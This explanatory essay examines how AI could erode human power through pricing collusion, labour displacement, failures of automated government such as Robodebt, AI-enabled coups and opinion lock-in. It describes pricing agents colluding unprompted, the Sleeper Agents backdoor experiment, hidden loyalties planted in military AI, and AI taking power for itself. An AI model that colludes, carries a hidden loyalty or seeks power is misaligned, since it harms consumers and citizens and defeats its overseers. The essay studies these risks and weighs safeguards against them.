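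Most research on this goes back to an experiment that Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. Two simulated sellers each used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries out actions and keeps a running estimate of the long-run profit each one brings in each situation. On every turn both chose one of 15 prices, knowing only what each had charged the turn before. They could not communicate, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate. The economists measured the outcome like this:

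*Profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)*

The result is 0 under full competition and 1 if the sellers earn as much as a single monopolist would. The algorithms averaged about 0.85, but the figure fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

To check whether the high prices came from collusion or just poor learning, the economists forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its price too, and within a few turns both were back near the old price. The programs had learned to punish undercutting, as members of a human cartel do. But they needed hundreds of thousands of turns to learn this, and few firms would wait that long.

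Language models need no such training. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises an experiment by Fish and colleagues in which language models set prices in a similar repeated market. The models kept prices above the competitive level although nobody had told them to collude. Prices were higher under instructions that stressed long-run profit than under instructions that also mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more units, so a manager could raise prices with harmless-looking wording.

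Whether high prices last depends on how much each seller cares about future profit. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 per period while both keep prices high. One that undercuts the other earns 18 once, but then a price war leaves both with 4 per period. Let *δ* be the weight a seller gives to the next period's profit compared with this one's. Keeping the price high pays if

*10 / (1 − δ) ≥ 18 + 4δ / (1 − δ)*

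which holds when *δ* is at least about 0.57. A patient seller with a *δ* of 0.9 values cooperation at 100 and undercutting at 54. An impatient one with a *δ* of 0.5 values them at 20 and 22, so it undercuts, and the high price collapses for both.

Most experiments use nearly identical agents, whereas real competitors differ in their patience, models, instructions and data. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that differences in patience make high prices harder to sustain. Laboratory results may therefore exaggerate the danger of collusion, but there is also evidence from real markets. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations, where pricing software spread from about 2017. In places with only two competing stations, profit margins rose only if both had adopted the software.

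AI agents can also divide a market among themselves. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on a 2024 experiment in which language models ran companies that repeatedly decided how much of several products to make. When the models could remember earlier rounds, their companies came to specialise in different products and so avoided competing, even though they never communicated directly.

Agents that buy also have weaknesses. In 2025 Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft built Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which, for example, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. All the models they tested tended to accept the first offer, which gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. *Institutional AI* also cites work by Affonso in which online platforms and sellers, each learning separately, came to exploit such biases at the customers' expense.

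People can reverse all of this fairly easily. If a regulator bans a pricing program or a company rewrites its instructions, prices can fall the next day, though customers seldom get their money back. But in these experiments, each seller's agent pursued the profit its owner wanted, and the market as a whole still served people worse. The argument about slow change applies the same idea to entire societies.

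### The gradual disempowerment argument

Paul Christiano made an early version of the argument in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. The essay includes an early form of the automated law enforcement scenario, in which systems pursue a measurable target instead of what people want, and it applies the same idea to wealth. Investors might own shares in ever more profitable companies while AI advisers only persuaded them that they were influencing the world. Some countries might notice and slow down, but they would fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". He also described a second danger, in which AI systems that seek influence behave well until society can no longer recover from their failure.

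Christiano's scenario assumes that developers fail to align AI with what people intend. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if AI systems follow instructions and none of them seeks power. Their case has four steps:

1. Economies and states serve people partly because they need them as workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. AI can replace people in each of these roles.
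3. The pressure to serve people then weakens.
4. Losses in one system, such as the economy, weaken the means of repair in others, such as politics, so people may never regain their influence.

#### Why societies serve people

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, argued in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025 that Western states have treated their citizens well for the last 200 or 300 years because they needed them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. He argued that states that educated people and gave them political power had better armies and more productive economies.

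States that live on oil offer a partial test of what happens when a government depends less on its citizens' work. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI by the amount of text it processes, claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have used oil money to pay for public jobs and services. But both are monarchies in which citizens have little say, so the comparison is better evidence that people would lose political influence than that they would lose income. Norway complicates the comparison further, because it was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one while saving much of the revenue in a public fund.

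The word "partly" in step 1 is important because laws, elections and moral beliefs also make governments serve people. Nobody knows how well these would work if the state no longer needed its citizens.

#### How replacement could spread

AI would replace people in different ways as workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers. Workers lose their jobs when a machine does the same task for less. Consumers matter less once companies sell mainly to one another and to the few people who own the machines. A government that collects 80% of its revenue from AI companies rather than from wages has less reason to keep people employed and more reason to look after those companies. An army that fights with drones needs fewer recruits.

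*Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, explains why nobody might stop the process. The first companies and politicians to rely on AI do better as a result, and their competitors copy them. Later, a board still has the formal authority to overrule its company's AI systems, but the company's share price may plunge if it does, because the AI systems' strategy was better.

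People would also have fewer ways to repair the damage. Workers can strike only if somebody needs their work. They could still protest, but Duvenaud fears that if 30 or 40% of people had time to protest every day, the state could not tolerate it as it does today and would restrict their freedom. Governments would also lose a reason to let people move about freely, because they would no longer need them to get to work.

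Duvenaud expects goods and services to become much cheaper and better at first, perhaps for a long time. The danger would come later, if a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's began to run short of something people also need, such as land or energy. A family living comfortably on an acre of land might then seem wasteful to whoever could use that acre more productively. According to the interview's summary, Duvenaud puts the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70 to 80%. This estimate is a personal judgement that also covers sudden AI takeovers. 80,000 Hours is very uncertain how likely gradual disempowerment is.

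### A machine's cost as a ceiling on wages

The loss of bargaining power is easiest to see in a single task. An employer who can choose between a person and a machine that do equally good work will pay the person no more than the machine would cost for the same output:

*Highest wage = hourly cost of the machine × (person's hourly output / machine's hourly output)*

Suppose an AI system checks 50 insurance claims an hour and costs $20 an hour to run, or $0.40 per claim. A person who checks 10 claims an hour can earn at most $4 an hour. If the system's cost halves, that maximum falls to $2, even though the person's skill and the cost of food and rent haven't changed.

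The ceiling applies only where a machine can do the whole task, customers do not prefer a person, and the law does not require one. People could do well for a long time if the tasks left to them became rarer but more valuable. In the model of *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), labour income near full automation depends on the product of two terms. The first reflects how much work only people can do and how much AI helps them do it, and the second reflects how productive the surrounding economy is. If the first shrank to a tenth of its size while the second grew twentyfold, labour income would double. If the second did not grow, labour income would fall by 90%.

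Economists often object that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, even if machines do everything better. Suppose machines are scarce and an hour of machine time is worth $1,000 in medical research. If a machine can check 50 insurance claims an hour, using it for claims costs $20 per claim in lost research. A person who checks 10 claims an hour could then earn up to $200 an hour.

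Whether comparative advantage protects wages depends on whether machines stay scarce. If machine time sold for $1,000 an hour, companies would have a strong incentive to build more machines until the price fell towards the cost of chips and electricity, and the ceiling on human wages would fall with it. Duvenaud adds that dealing with slow and unreliable people could cost a highly automated company more than their work is worth. Comparative advantage means there is some work people can usefully do, but it doesn't set a minimum on how much that work pays.

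### Objections and replies

The researcher Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people might lose their wages and still own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, people can tax those wages, or competition among easily copied systems may push them down to what the systems cost to run. Davidson expects extreme inequality among people rather than the disempowerment of everyone. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that shareholders already profit from companies they barely understand.

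*Also very rough response* defends the paper by arguing that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. In a fully automated economy, everyone would be in the pensioner's position. Owning something in name also doesn't mean controlling it. Britain's tax authority, for example, collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how it is spent.

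Duvenaud cites the English aristocracy as a precedent for gradual disempowerment. Before the Industrial Revolution it owned the land and had the political connections, but it mostly missed out on the new wealth. Another participant in the exchange with Davidson objects that the English monarchy's decline looks more like a violent takeover, since Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and James II was overthrown. The aristocracy is the better precedent because it lost influence while keeping much of its property, although it lost that influence to other people rather than to AI.

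Voters could also tax AI and share out the proceeds before they lose the power to do so. *Position* recommends passing such a tax early for this reason. Duvenaud doubts that it would be enough, because competition with other countries would limit what any governing party could do. If everyone lived on payments from a fixed budget, one group could gain only at another's expense, which would make it harder for citizens to act together. Duvenaud concedes, however, that people could win a larger budget. Norway's example suggests that a country can share a windfall widely if its institutions are strong before the money arrives.

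Davidson's broadest objection is that aligned AI would defend its users' interests. Leaders could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading. Few countries and companies lead in AI, so they might well be able to coordinate. The process would also be slow enough for people to study it and respond. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

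*Also very rough response* asks whose interests the AI would be aligned with. If a government's AI systems serve the state as an institution, officials may end up approving whatever the systems propose. If the systems serve the president personally, the country has moved towards dictatorship. Another participant adds that leaders may knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a century of wealth and power before their AI takes over, which would put pressure on their rivals to do the same. Davidson asks why officials would not foresee this and change the systems' goals.

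Both sides think that most people could lose their economic bargaining power, but they disagree about whether the few at the top would keep control. Davidson's version, in which they do, has little to reassure people who own no shares. But it changes the remedy, because a small group of powerful people can be opposed, taxed or voted out while institutions still work. It also raises the separate question of whether such a group might seize power on purpose.

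Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that the scenario leaves out resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the decline worse, as Kasirzadeh does for accumulative risk, but that neither account includes feedback that would slow it down. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, which is why a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. Fear of losing their jobs could lead workers to organise long before machines replaced most of them.

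This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose power smoothly, but it does not show that their resistance would succeed. Jedlička thinks major social conflict could accompany the spread of AI and that several futures are possible. Duvenaud also describes mass protest, and predicts that governments would suppress it. Resistance is most likely to succeed early, while employers and armies still need people.

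### What the labour data show

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence on jobs, drawn from payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. The economists found no sign of widespread job losses. But among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in occupations where AI can do much of the work was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap among the young has widened steadily since the economists first reported it in August 2025.

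The figure does not mean that 19% of these young people are unemployed, since some will have found other kinds of work and employers may have hired fewer newcomers without dismissing anyone. The cause is also in dispute. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates after the first version of the study came out, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues had tried to control for other economic shocks. Rates rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, so the effects of interest rates and AI are hard to separate.

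Even if the cause were settled, the long-run question would remain open. The gradual disempowerment argument is compatible with years of high employment while AI still needs human help, so the lack of widespread job losses does not refute it. The gap among young workers does not confirm it, because earlier technologies also destroyed some jobs and people eventually moved into new ones. The argument depends on whether AI will leave enough well-paid new tasks for people, which payroll records from 2026 cannot show.

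The share of national income that goes to workers bears more directly on the argument. In the United States it fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, according to official figures cited in *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026). That was before ChatGPT, so a further fall would not by itself show that AI was the cause. The paper estimates that more automation would lower workers' share again but raise average wages. If total income doubled from 100 to 200 while workers' share fell from 60% to 40%, workers would earn 80 instead of 60, but the economy would depend on them less.

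## Politics: automated government and the concentration of power

People who lose their economic bargaining power can still vote, sue and protest, so their chance of winning it back depends on political institutions. AI could weaken those institutions if officials automate decisions about citizens and fail to correct the errors, if a small group uses AI to seize the state, or if public opinion narrows until few people press for change. Errors in automated decisions have already harmed hundreds of thousands of people, even though the software was much simpler than today's AI. The evidence on coups and narrowing public opinion consists of arguments, models and early experiments.

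### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government ran an automated scheme, called Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. A royal commission, the country's most powerful kind of public inquiry, published its findings in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview of how the scheme worked and why it lasted.

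Australian law bases each welfare payment on what a person earned in that fortnight, but the tax office knew only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole year. Robodebt's software compared the tax office's figure with the income the person had declared to the welfare department. If the two differed and the person did not explain the difference online, the software divided the tax office's figure evenly across the fortnights in the period and recalculated the benefit.

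Suppose a woman is unemployed for 13 fortnights and then earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the next 13. She correctly declares no income while she is on benefits, and stops reporting once she has a job. The software averages her A$26,000 over the whole year, which comes to A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the software calculates that she was overpaid by A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights she was unemployed. She owes nothing, but she gets a bill for A$5,850, which a 10% penalty raises to A$6,435.

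Before Robodebt, a mismatch with the tax figures was only a reason to investigate. Staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and asked employers for details. The new scheme covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and ministers expected it to provide most of a A$1.7 billion saving. The software acted unless the welfare recipient stopped it, and recipients often did not know they could. In the pilots, only about 40% of people got in touch. Officials left the responsible division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would use the website. They also demanded details of earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months.

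Government lawyers warned in late 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. The 2015 proposal to cabinet omitted this warning and falsely stated that the way of calculating payments would not change. From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notices a week. By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many debts that were demonstrably wrong, but the scheme continued for almost three more years.

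Several checks failed during that time. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, examined the scheme in 2017 and accepted the departments' assurances. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* later found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. Members of the appeals tribunal ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those people's cases but could easily ignore the reasoning because the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, and it did so. In August 2018 outside solicitors reached the same conclusion as the tribunal members in a draft opinion, but nobody asked them to finish it.

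When a recipient named Masterton went to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt to zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule. A second case, brought by a recipient named Amato, and advice from the government's own Solicitor-General led the government to stop basing debts on averaging in November 2019. The following year it agreed to cancel these debts, which totalled A$1.751 billion, and to refund the A$746 million that about 381,000 people had already paid. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million, which would bring the total to about A$2.4 billion, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*.

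Compensation could not undo all of the harm. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports that the royal commission found the scheme had caused at least three known suicides. Other victims went through divorce or bankruptcy. According to *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the inquiry, the scheme also made many people less willing to trust government services or deal with them.

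Robodebt is strong evidence for premise 2, that some bad decisions will go uncorrected for too long. It is weaker evidence that machines take control, because ministers and senior officials could have stopped the software at any time and had the information they needed to do so. Automation mattered because it let them treat hundreds of thousands of people unlawfully with few staff. The scheme did irreversible harm to some of its victims, but it was not a lock-in, because Australia's long-run political future was never at stake.

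### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Australian judges ended Robodebt soon after the question reached them. In the Netherlands, the highest administrative court upheld an equally destructive rule for years.

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance and must later be able to show that they paid their own share of the costs. If they could not prove that they had paid all of it, the tax authority reclaimed the entire benefit. A family that had received €12,000 and could not account for the last €300 of its own share had to repay the full €12,000. From 2013 the authority also used a self-learning model that gave each application a risk score, and officials examined the highest-scoring applications without seeing why they had scored so high. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the model had used applicants' nationality as a risk factor until 2018, and that this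 was unlawful and discriminatory.

The model was only partly responsible for the scandal, though public debate often blames it for all of it. It influenced which parents came under suspicion, but people adopted and enforced the all-or-nothing rule that then ruined those parents financially. Many victims never had a high risk score and came under investigation because officials suspected their childminding agency. In the best-known case, which began in 2014, the tax authority stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used one agency in Eindhoven.

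The National Ombudsman criticised the Eindhoven case in August 2017. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, kept approving the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded in its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee also criticised parliament and the administrative courts. The government resigned a month later. In 2021 the Council of State's judges admitted that they had kept to the strict interpretation for too long.

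By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000, and many were still waiting for a decision on their full losses. About 2,000 children of affected parents had spent time in care, but this figure does not show how many were removed because of the scandal. Statistics Netherlands compared these families with similar ones and found no sign that the scandal had caused removals on a large scale. Compensation cannot restore the years at home that any child lost because of it.

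Both governments eventually reversed course under pressure from journalists, lawyers, members of parliament and, in the end, judges, none of whom they controlled. Robodebt was also easier for outsiders to challenge than modern AI might be, because its rule fits into a sentence and anyone with a few payslips could show that it was wrong. The Dutch risk model was harder to challenge, since even the officials who acted on its scores could not explain them.

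### What Diella has decided

Diella, Albania's AI "minister", started in January 2025 as an assistant on the government's online portal, helping citizens get official documents. When Prime Minister Edi Rama promoted it, he promised that it would make public tenders completely free of corruption.

Nobody has publicly identified a contract that Diella awarded or refused. The presidential decree that set up the post made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so a person holds the formal authority. Nothing published so far shows that Diella has effective authority either. Using software as a minister also doesn't rule out corruption, because the people who write its instructions and choose its data can take bribes. In December 2025 anti-corruption prosecutors accused the head of the state agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders, and a court ordered house arrest.

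### How AI could help a small group seize a state

Courts and elections can still check a government that harms its citizens by mistake. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a few people could use AI to remove those checks on purpose. It covers armed coups and "self-coups", in which an elected leader illegally takes the powers of parliament and the courts. Tom Davidson considers this danger far likelier than a gradual loss of power by everyone. His AXRP interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), begins with how coups work without AI.

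Someone who wants to seize a state needs other people to occupy buildings, arrest opponents, run the ministries and keep the plan secret, and these people can refuse. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. A commander later testified that he had received an order to drag the members out and had not passed it on. Enough members got inside to vote 190 to 0 against martial law, and Yoon gave in about six hours after declaring it.

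The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is to be exposed. Suppose each participant has a 1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. A plot that needs 1,000 people then has about a 0.004% chance of staying secret, while one that needs ten has a 90% chance. The difference is smaller in practice because conspirators choose their accomplices carefully and keep most soldiers ignorant until the last moment. But each job that a machine can do still means one fewer person who might refuse to take part or reveal the plot.

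Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar name three conditions that would make such a coup easier.

The most straightforward way AI could concentrate power is by obeying a leader instead of the law. An army could build its drones and planning systems to obey the chain of command, with the head of state at the top. A human officer ordered to fire on parliament could recognise the order as illegal, but a machine designed only to obey would carry it out.

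A company executive, a foreign spy or a small group of engineers could also give a system a hidden loyalty, training it to behave normally until a particular moment and then serve them. Experiments suggest this is technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. If systems with a hidden loyalty later helped build their successors, they might pass it on, and one act of sabotage could spread through a whole government.

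The third condition is exclusive access. If one company or agency had AI that was much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design, its leaders could run a vast number of copies at once. A handful of people could then do the work of a ministry's staff with no employees who might object. If AI also speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could widen before rivals or regulators understood what was happening.

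A coup can fail even after its leaders seize the capital, because they still need people to obey them. In March 1920 right-wing troops took Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Civil servants ignored his instructions, workers held a general strike, and Kapp fled after four days. Davidson and his colleagues argue that a strike defeats a government that needs the strikers, and that refusing to work would have much less effect if machines ran the power stations and the ministries. A self-coup can also look legal, because elections and courts can continue in a form that no longer threatens the leader.

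Opponents of a coup, such as parliaments, newspapers and loyal army units, could also use AI to search for signs of a plot, plan a defence or check whether an order is legal. This objection is strong if several groups have AI of similar quality, but it fails if the plotters have exclusive access. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore proposes spreading data centres and the essential parts of chip production across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties. However, wider access also gives more people the means to misuse powerful systems.

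People who used AI to seize a country would also have to trust that AI. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* points out that they could not easily use other people to keep it under control, so a misaligned system might take power for itself. This risk might deter a careful leader, but a reckless one could lose the country to the AI, which makes the danger worse for everyone else.

Finally, developers and governments can train military and government AI to refuse clearly illegal orders from anyone, let outside experts inspect it for hidden loyalties, and require several people from different institutions to approve any change to its instructions. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. Three succeeded, which gives some grounds for hope that such inspections can work. The fourth team failed; it could only question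 the model and had no access to its parameters or training data. An outside inspector with only an ordinary customer's access would be in the same position.

No one has attempted a coup of this kind, and no army could hold a country today without soldiers. The argument persuasively explains why coups fail and what would change if machines replaced the people who can refuse orders. It does not establish whether AI and robots will be able to replace them before the safeguards are in place. How long such a regime could keep power is a separate question.

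### A feedback loop between users and models

Citizens can correct a government's mistakes only if enough of them can imagine doing things differently. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest that language models could gradually reduce the variety of opinions. Developers train models on what people write and prefer, people adopt some of what they read in the models' answers, and developers then train the next models on these people's opinions. Qiu and colleagues fear that whole populations could in this way come to hold false beliefs too confidently to change their minds. They call this lock-in, a narrower use of the term than the lock-in of a whole society's future.

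Their mathematical model has one AI adviser and *N* − 1 users, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. In each round, every user makes a new, inexact measurement. The users report their current belief and how sure they are of it, and the adviser combines the reports and announces the result. Nobody accounts for their own opinion already being part of the adviser's answer, so everyone counts the same evidence twice, and again in the next round.

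Let *λ₁* be how much the adviser trusts each user and *λ₂* how much each user trusts the adviser, where 1 means that they trust the other's stated confidence fully. The group is certain to end up with a false belief if

*(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1*

and otherwise it finds the truth. With 100 users and trust of 0.2 in both directions, the product is 4 and the group goes wrong. With trust of 0.05, it is 0.25 and the group gets the right answer. Above the threshold, the recycled confidence grows by a constant percentage each round, like a debt at compound interest, while the real evidence grows only by a fixed amount. Chance errors in the early rounds therefore outweigh everything that people measure later.

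Having millions of users lowers the threshold for a chatbot less than the original formula suggests because, as Qiu and colleagues note, people give each opinion less weight when it comes from a larger group. If the adviser divides a total trust of 1 equally among its users, *λ₁* is 1/(*N* − 1), the number of users cancels out, and the condition becomes *λ₂* > 1. People would then have to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. This is a much more demanding condition, though some people already meet it on some subjects.

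Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. The model played 100 people with differing views on a question from an online debating forum, such as whether a falling population is good for future generations. It also played an expert who saw and summarised everyone's opinions. On all four questions, the group drifted towards one end of the range of opinion. In the most fully described example, two opposed camps became a single cluster near one extreme after 200 rounds. The simulated people received no new facts from outside, and the researchers told them how much to trust the expert. Copies of one model may also agree more readily than real people do.

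The most interesting test used WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had over a year on a website that gave access to ChatGPT. Qiu and colleagues extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, from broad subjects down to specific ideas. They then measured how far apart the concepts in users' messages were in the tree. Their main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

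Over the year, the variety of these concepts fell among people who used GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5. The results were more consistent for the website's switches to newer versions of a model. After each of the three switches in the data, the trend in variety bent downwards on the main measure. Qiu and colleagues reasoned that most other influences change smoothly, so a sudden bend on the date of a switch suggests that the new version caused it. But when they followed the most active 1% of users individually, only two of six measures showed a statistically significant fall, and the main measure narrowly missed significance.

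These data are at best an early warning sign. They record what people typed into a chatbot, and those messages can become less varied because people find new uses for the chatbot, even if their opinions stay the same. Qiu and colleagues do not know why the drops happened and say other causes remain possible. They recommend randomised experiments, which AI companies could run most easily because they control which version each user sees. Fact-checking and models that learn from sources other than people's opinions also work against the loop. In a democracy, people who oppose the majority view have strong reasons to keep arguing for their own.

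### Short-sighted policy as a cause of disempowerment

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) links public attention to the loss of human control. AI systems that select news for its emotional impact would keep governments busy with visible crises. Money and experts would move from prevention to emergency response, until officials no longer understood long-term problems well enough to question what AI recommended. Handing more decisions to AI would then look sensible, and the remaining human skills would decay further.

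Sahoo expresses the decline as an equation for human decision-making capacity, *C*:

*C next year = C this year × (1 − δD − α)*

Here *D* is the share of decisions that officials leave to AI, *δ* is the yearly loss of skill from delegating, and *α* is an additional loss in years when people do not use their skills. With Sahoo's main values (*δ* = 0.08 and *α* = 0.09), a government that delegates every decision loses 17% of its remaining capacity each year and has about 6% left after 15 years. Sahoo estimates that the loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or after 8 to 50 years with other values.

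Sahoo's equation has no term for hiring or training people, so capacity can never rise. This makes irreversibility part of the equation, and changing the parameter values affects only how soon it arrives. Sahoo treats the fact that every set of values leads to the same end as a sign of robustness, but it follows from the missing term.

The historical evidence is a single case, the American federal budget. According to Sahoo, yearly spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, after adjusting for inflation, or from about 86% of federal spending to 52%. The dollar figures and the percentages are inconsistent, because the federal government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007, and $150 billion is only around 5% of that. A fall in prevention spending after the 2008 crisis would fit the theory, but it would also fit a change in political priorities unrelated to lost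 expertise.

The first step of the argument is plausible, since skills fade when people stop using them. The claim that governments could not rebuild them has little support so far. Robodebt offers a small counterexample. When its website failed, the department quickly took on large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries. This cost money and did not replace experienced investigators, but the government could still respond without its software.

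### Keeping decisions reversible

Governments can take steps to ensure that they can later withdraw a decision or a system. A sunset clause, for example, makes a law expire on a set date unless parliament renews it. Such a clause would let a ministry use an AI system for, say, three years, after which somebody would have to argue publicly for keeping it.

Sunset clauses have a mixed record. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress gave the government new surveillance powers in the Patriot Act and set 16 of its sections to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It extended the other two several times, and they lapsed in March 2020 when Congress failed to agree on another renewal. The clauses forced repeated debates and ended some powers, but only after more than 18 years. An expiry date for an AI system would be weaker still if the ministry had dismissed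 everyone who could do the work without it, because parliament would have to choose between renewing the system and ending the service.

Officials in the Netherlands and Germany did return to the old method of voting. In 2006 Dutch activists showed on television how to tamper with the voting computers that most of the country used. The government withdrew them, and Dutch voters have used paper ballots since 2009. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2009 that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without special technical knowledge, which the voting machines of the time did not allow. Going back was easy in both countries because thousands of volunteers still knew how to count paper ballots.

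A right of appeal helps individuals more reliably than it stops a bad system. Robodebt's victims who appealed often won, but the department kept charging everyone else. Several of the 57 recommendations in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) address this problem. The commission wanted the tribunal's successor to publish important welfare rulings and officials to bring them to the attention of the department's head. For automated decisions, it recommended a clear path to review, explanations in plain language, publication of the algorithms so that independent experts can examine them, and a body with the power to audit them.

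The government accepted 56 of the recommendations at least in principle, but it promised only to consider a legal framework and an audit body for automated decisions, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. Some other reforms, to the budget process and the Ombudsman, are in force. In March 2026 the member of parliament Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger rules on automated decisions in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*. The legal scholar Terry Carney, whose criticism of averaging had influenced one of the ignored tribunal rulings, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better and may help against large-scale harm, though nobody has tested this, and that they do little about the political causes.

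Courts can also act before a scandal develops. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government databases to predict who might commit welfare fraud, because people could not check how it worked and the law did not protect their privacy well enough. European law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, but officials could evade the restriction by having a person sign each decision. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency Schufa that producing a credit score already counts as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The ruling applies the distinction between formal and effective authority, although a citizen still has to prove how much the lender relied on the score.

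Separate control means that no single person or institution can change or command all the AI systems a state depends on. Parliament, the courts and the army could use systems from different suppliers, with separate people in charge of each. If each system had an independent 5% chance of containing a hidden loyalty, the chance that all three did would be 1 in 8,000, compared with 5% if all three institutions used the same model.

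There is little direct evidence on whether separate control works for AI. The closest case so far is Anthropic's refusal to let the American military use its models to develop autonomous weapons. A company outside the chain of command set a limit, but the government could still buy from competitors with fewer objections. A supplier's refusal therefore protects the public only if other suppliers would also refuse, or if a law prevents the government from buying from one that wouldn't.

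## How a regime run by AI could last

Premise 4 is that AI can keep results in place far longer than human institutions have lasted. Rulers have long wanted such permanence. In the fourteenth century BC, the Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten stopped the worship of every god except Aten, the sun disc, and gave his monuments names such as "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After he died, Egyptians gradually returned to their old gods and tore down much of what he had built. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, mentions his case and argues that AGI could give a future ruler like him the means to succeed.

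### Why past regimes ended

Dictatorships usually survive the death of a leader in office. The political scientists Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. In 87% of cases the regime was still intact through the following year, according to *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016). They reported in Good Authority that coups took place in 6% of the years in which a dictator died in office, compared with 32% when dictators lost power in other ways. This comparison overstates the stabilizing effect of a death, since dictators who lose power in other ways often do so because powerful people already wanted change.

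A leader's death can change what a regime does. The economist Bryan Caplan, in Econlib's *What the Future* (2005), points out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives after Mao. In both countries the ruling party stayed in power but its values drifted, and Caplan sees succession as by far the biggest source of this ideological change. By contrast, an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite, suggests that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged.

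Rebellions succeed when soldiers and officials join them or stand aside, or when the rebels are strong enough to win anyway. Foreign powers can destroy a regime by invading it, as the Allies did in Germany, or undermine it by example. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. New technology can also change values. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread.

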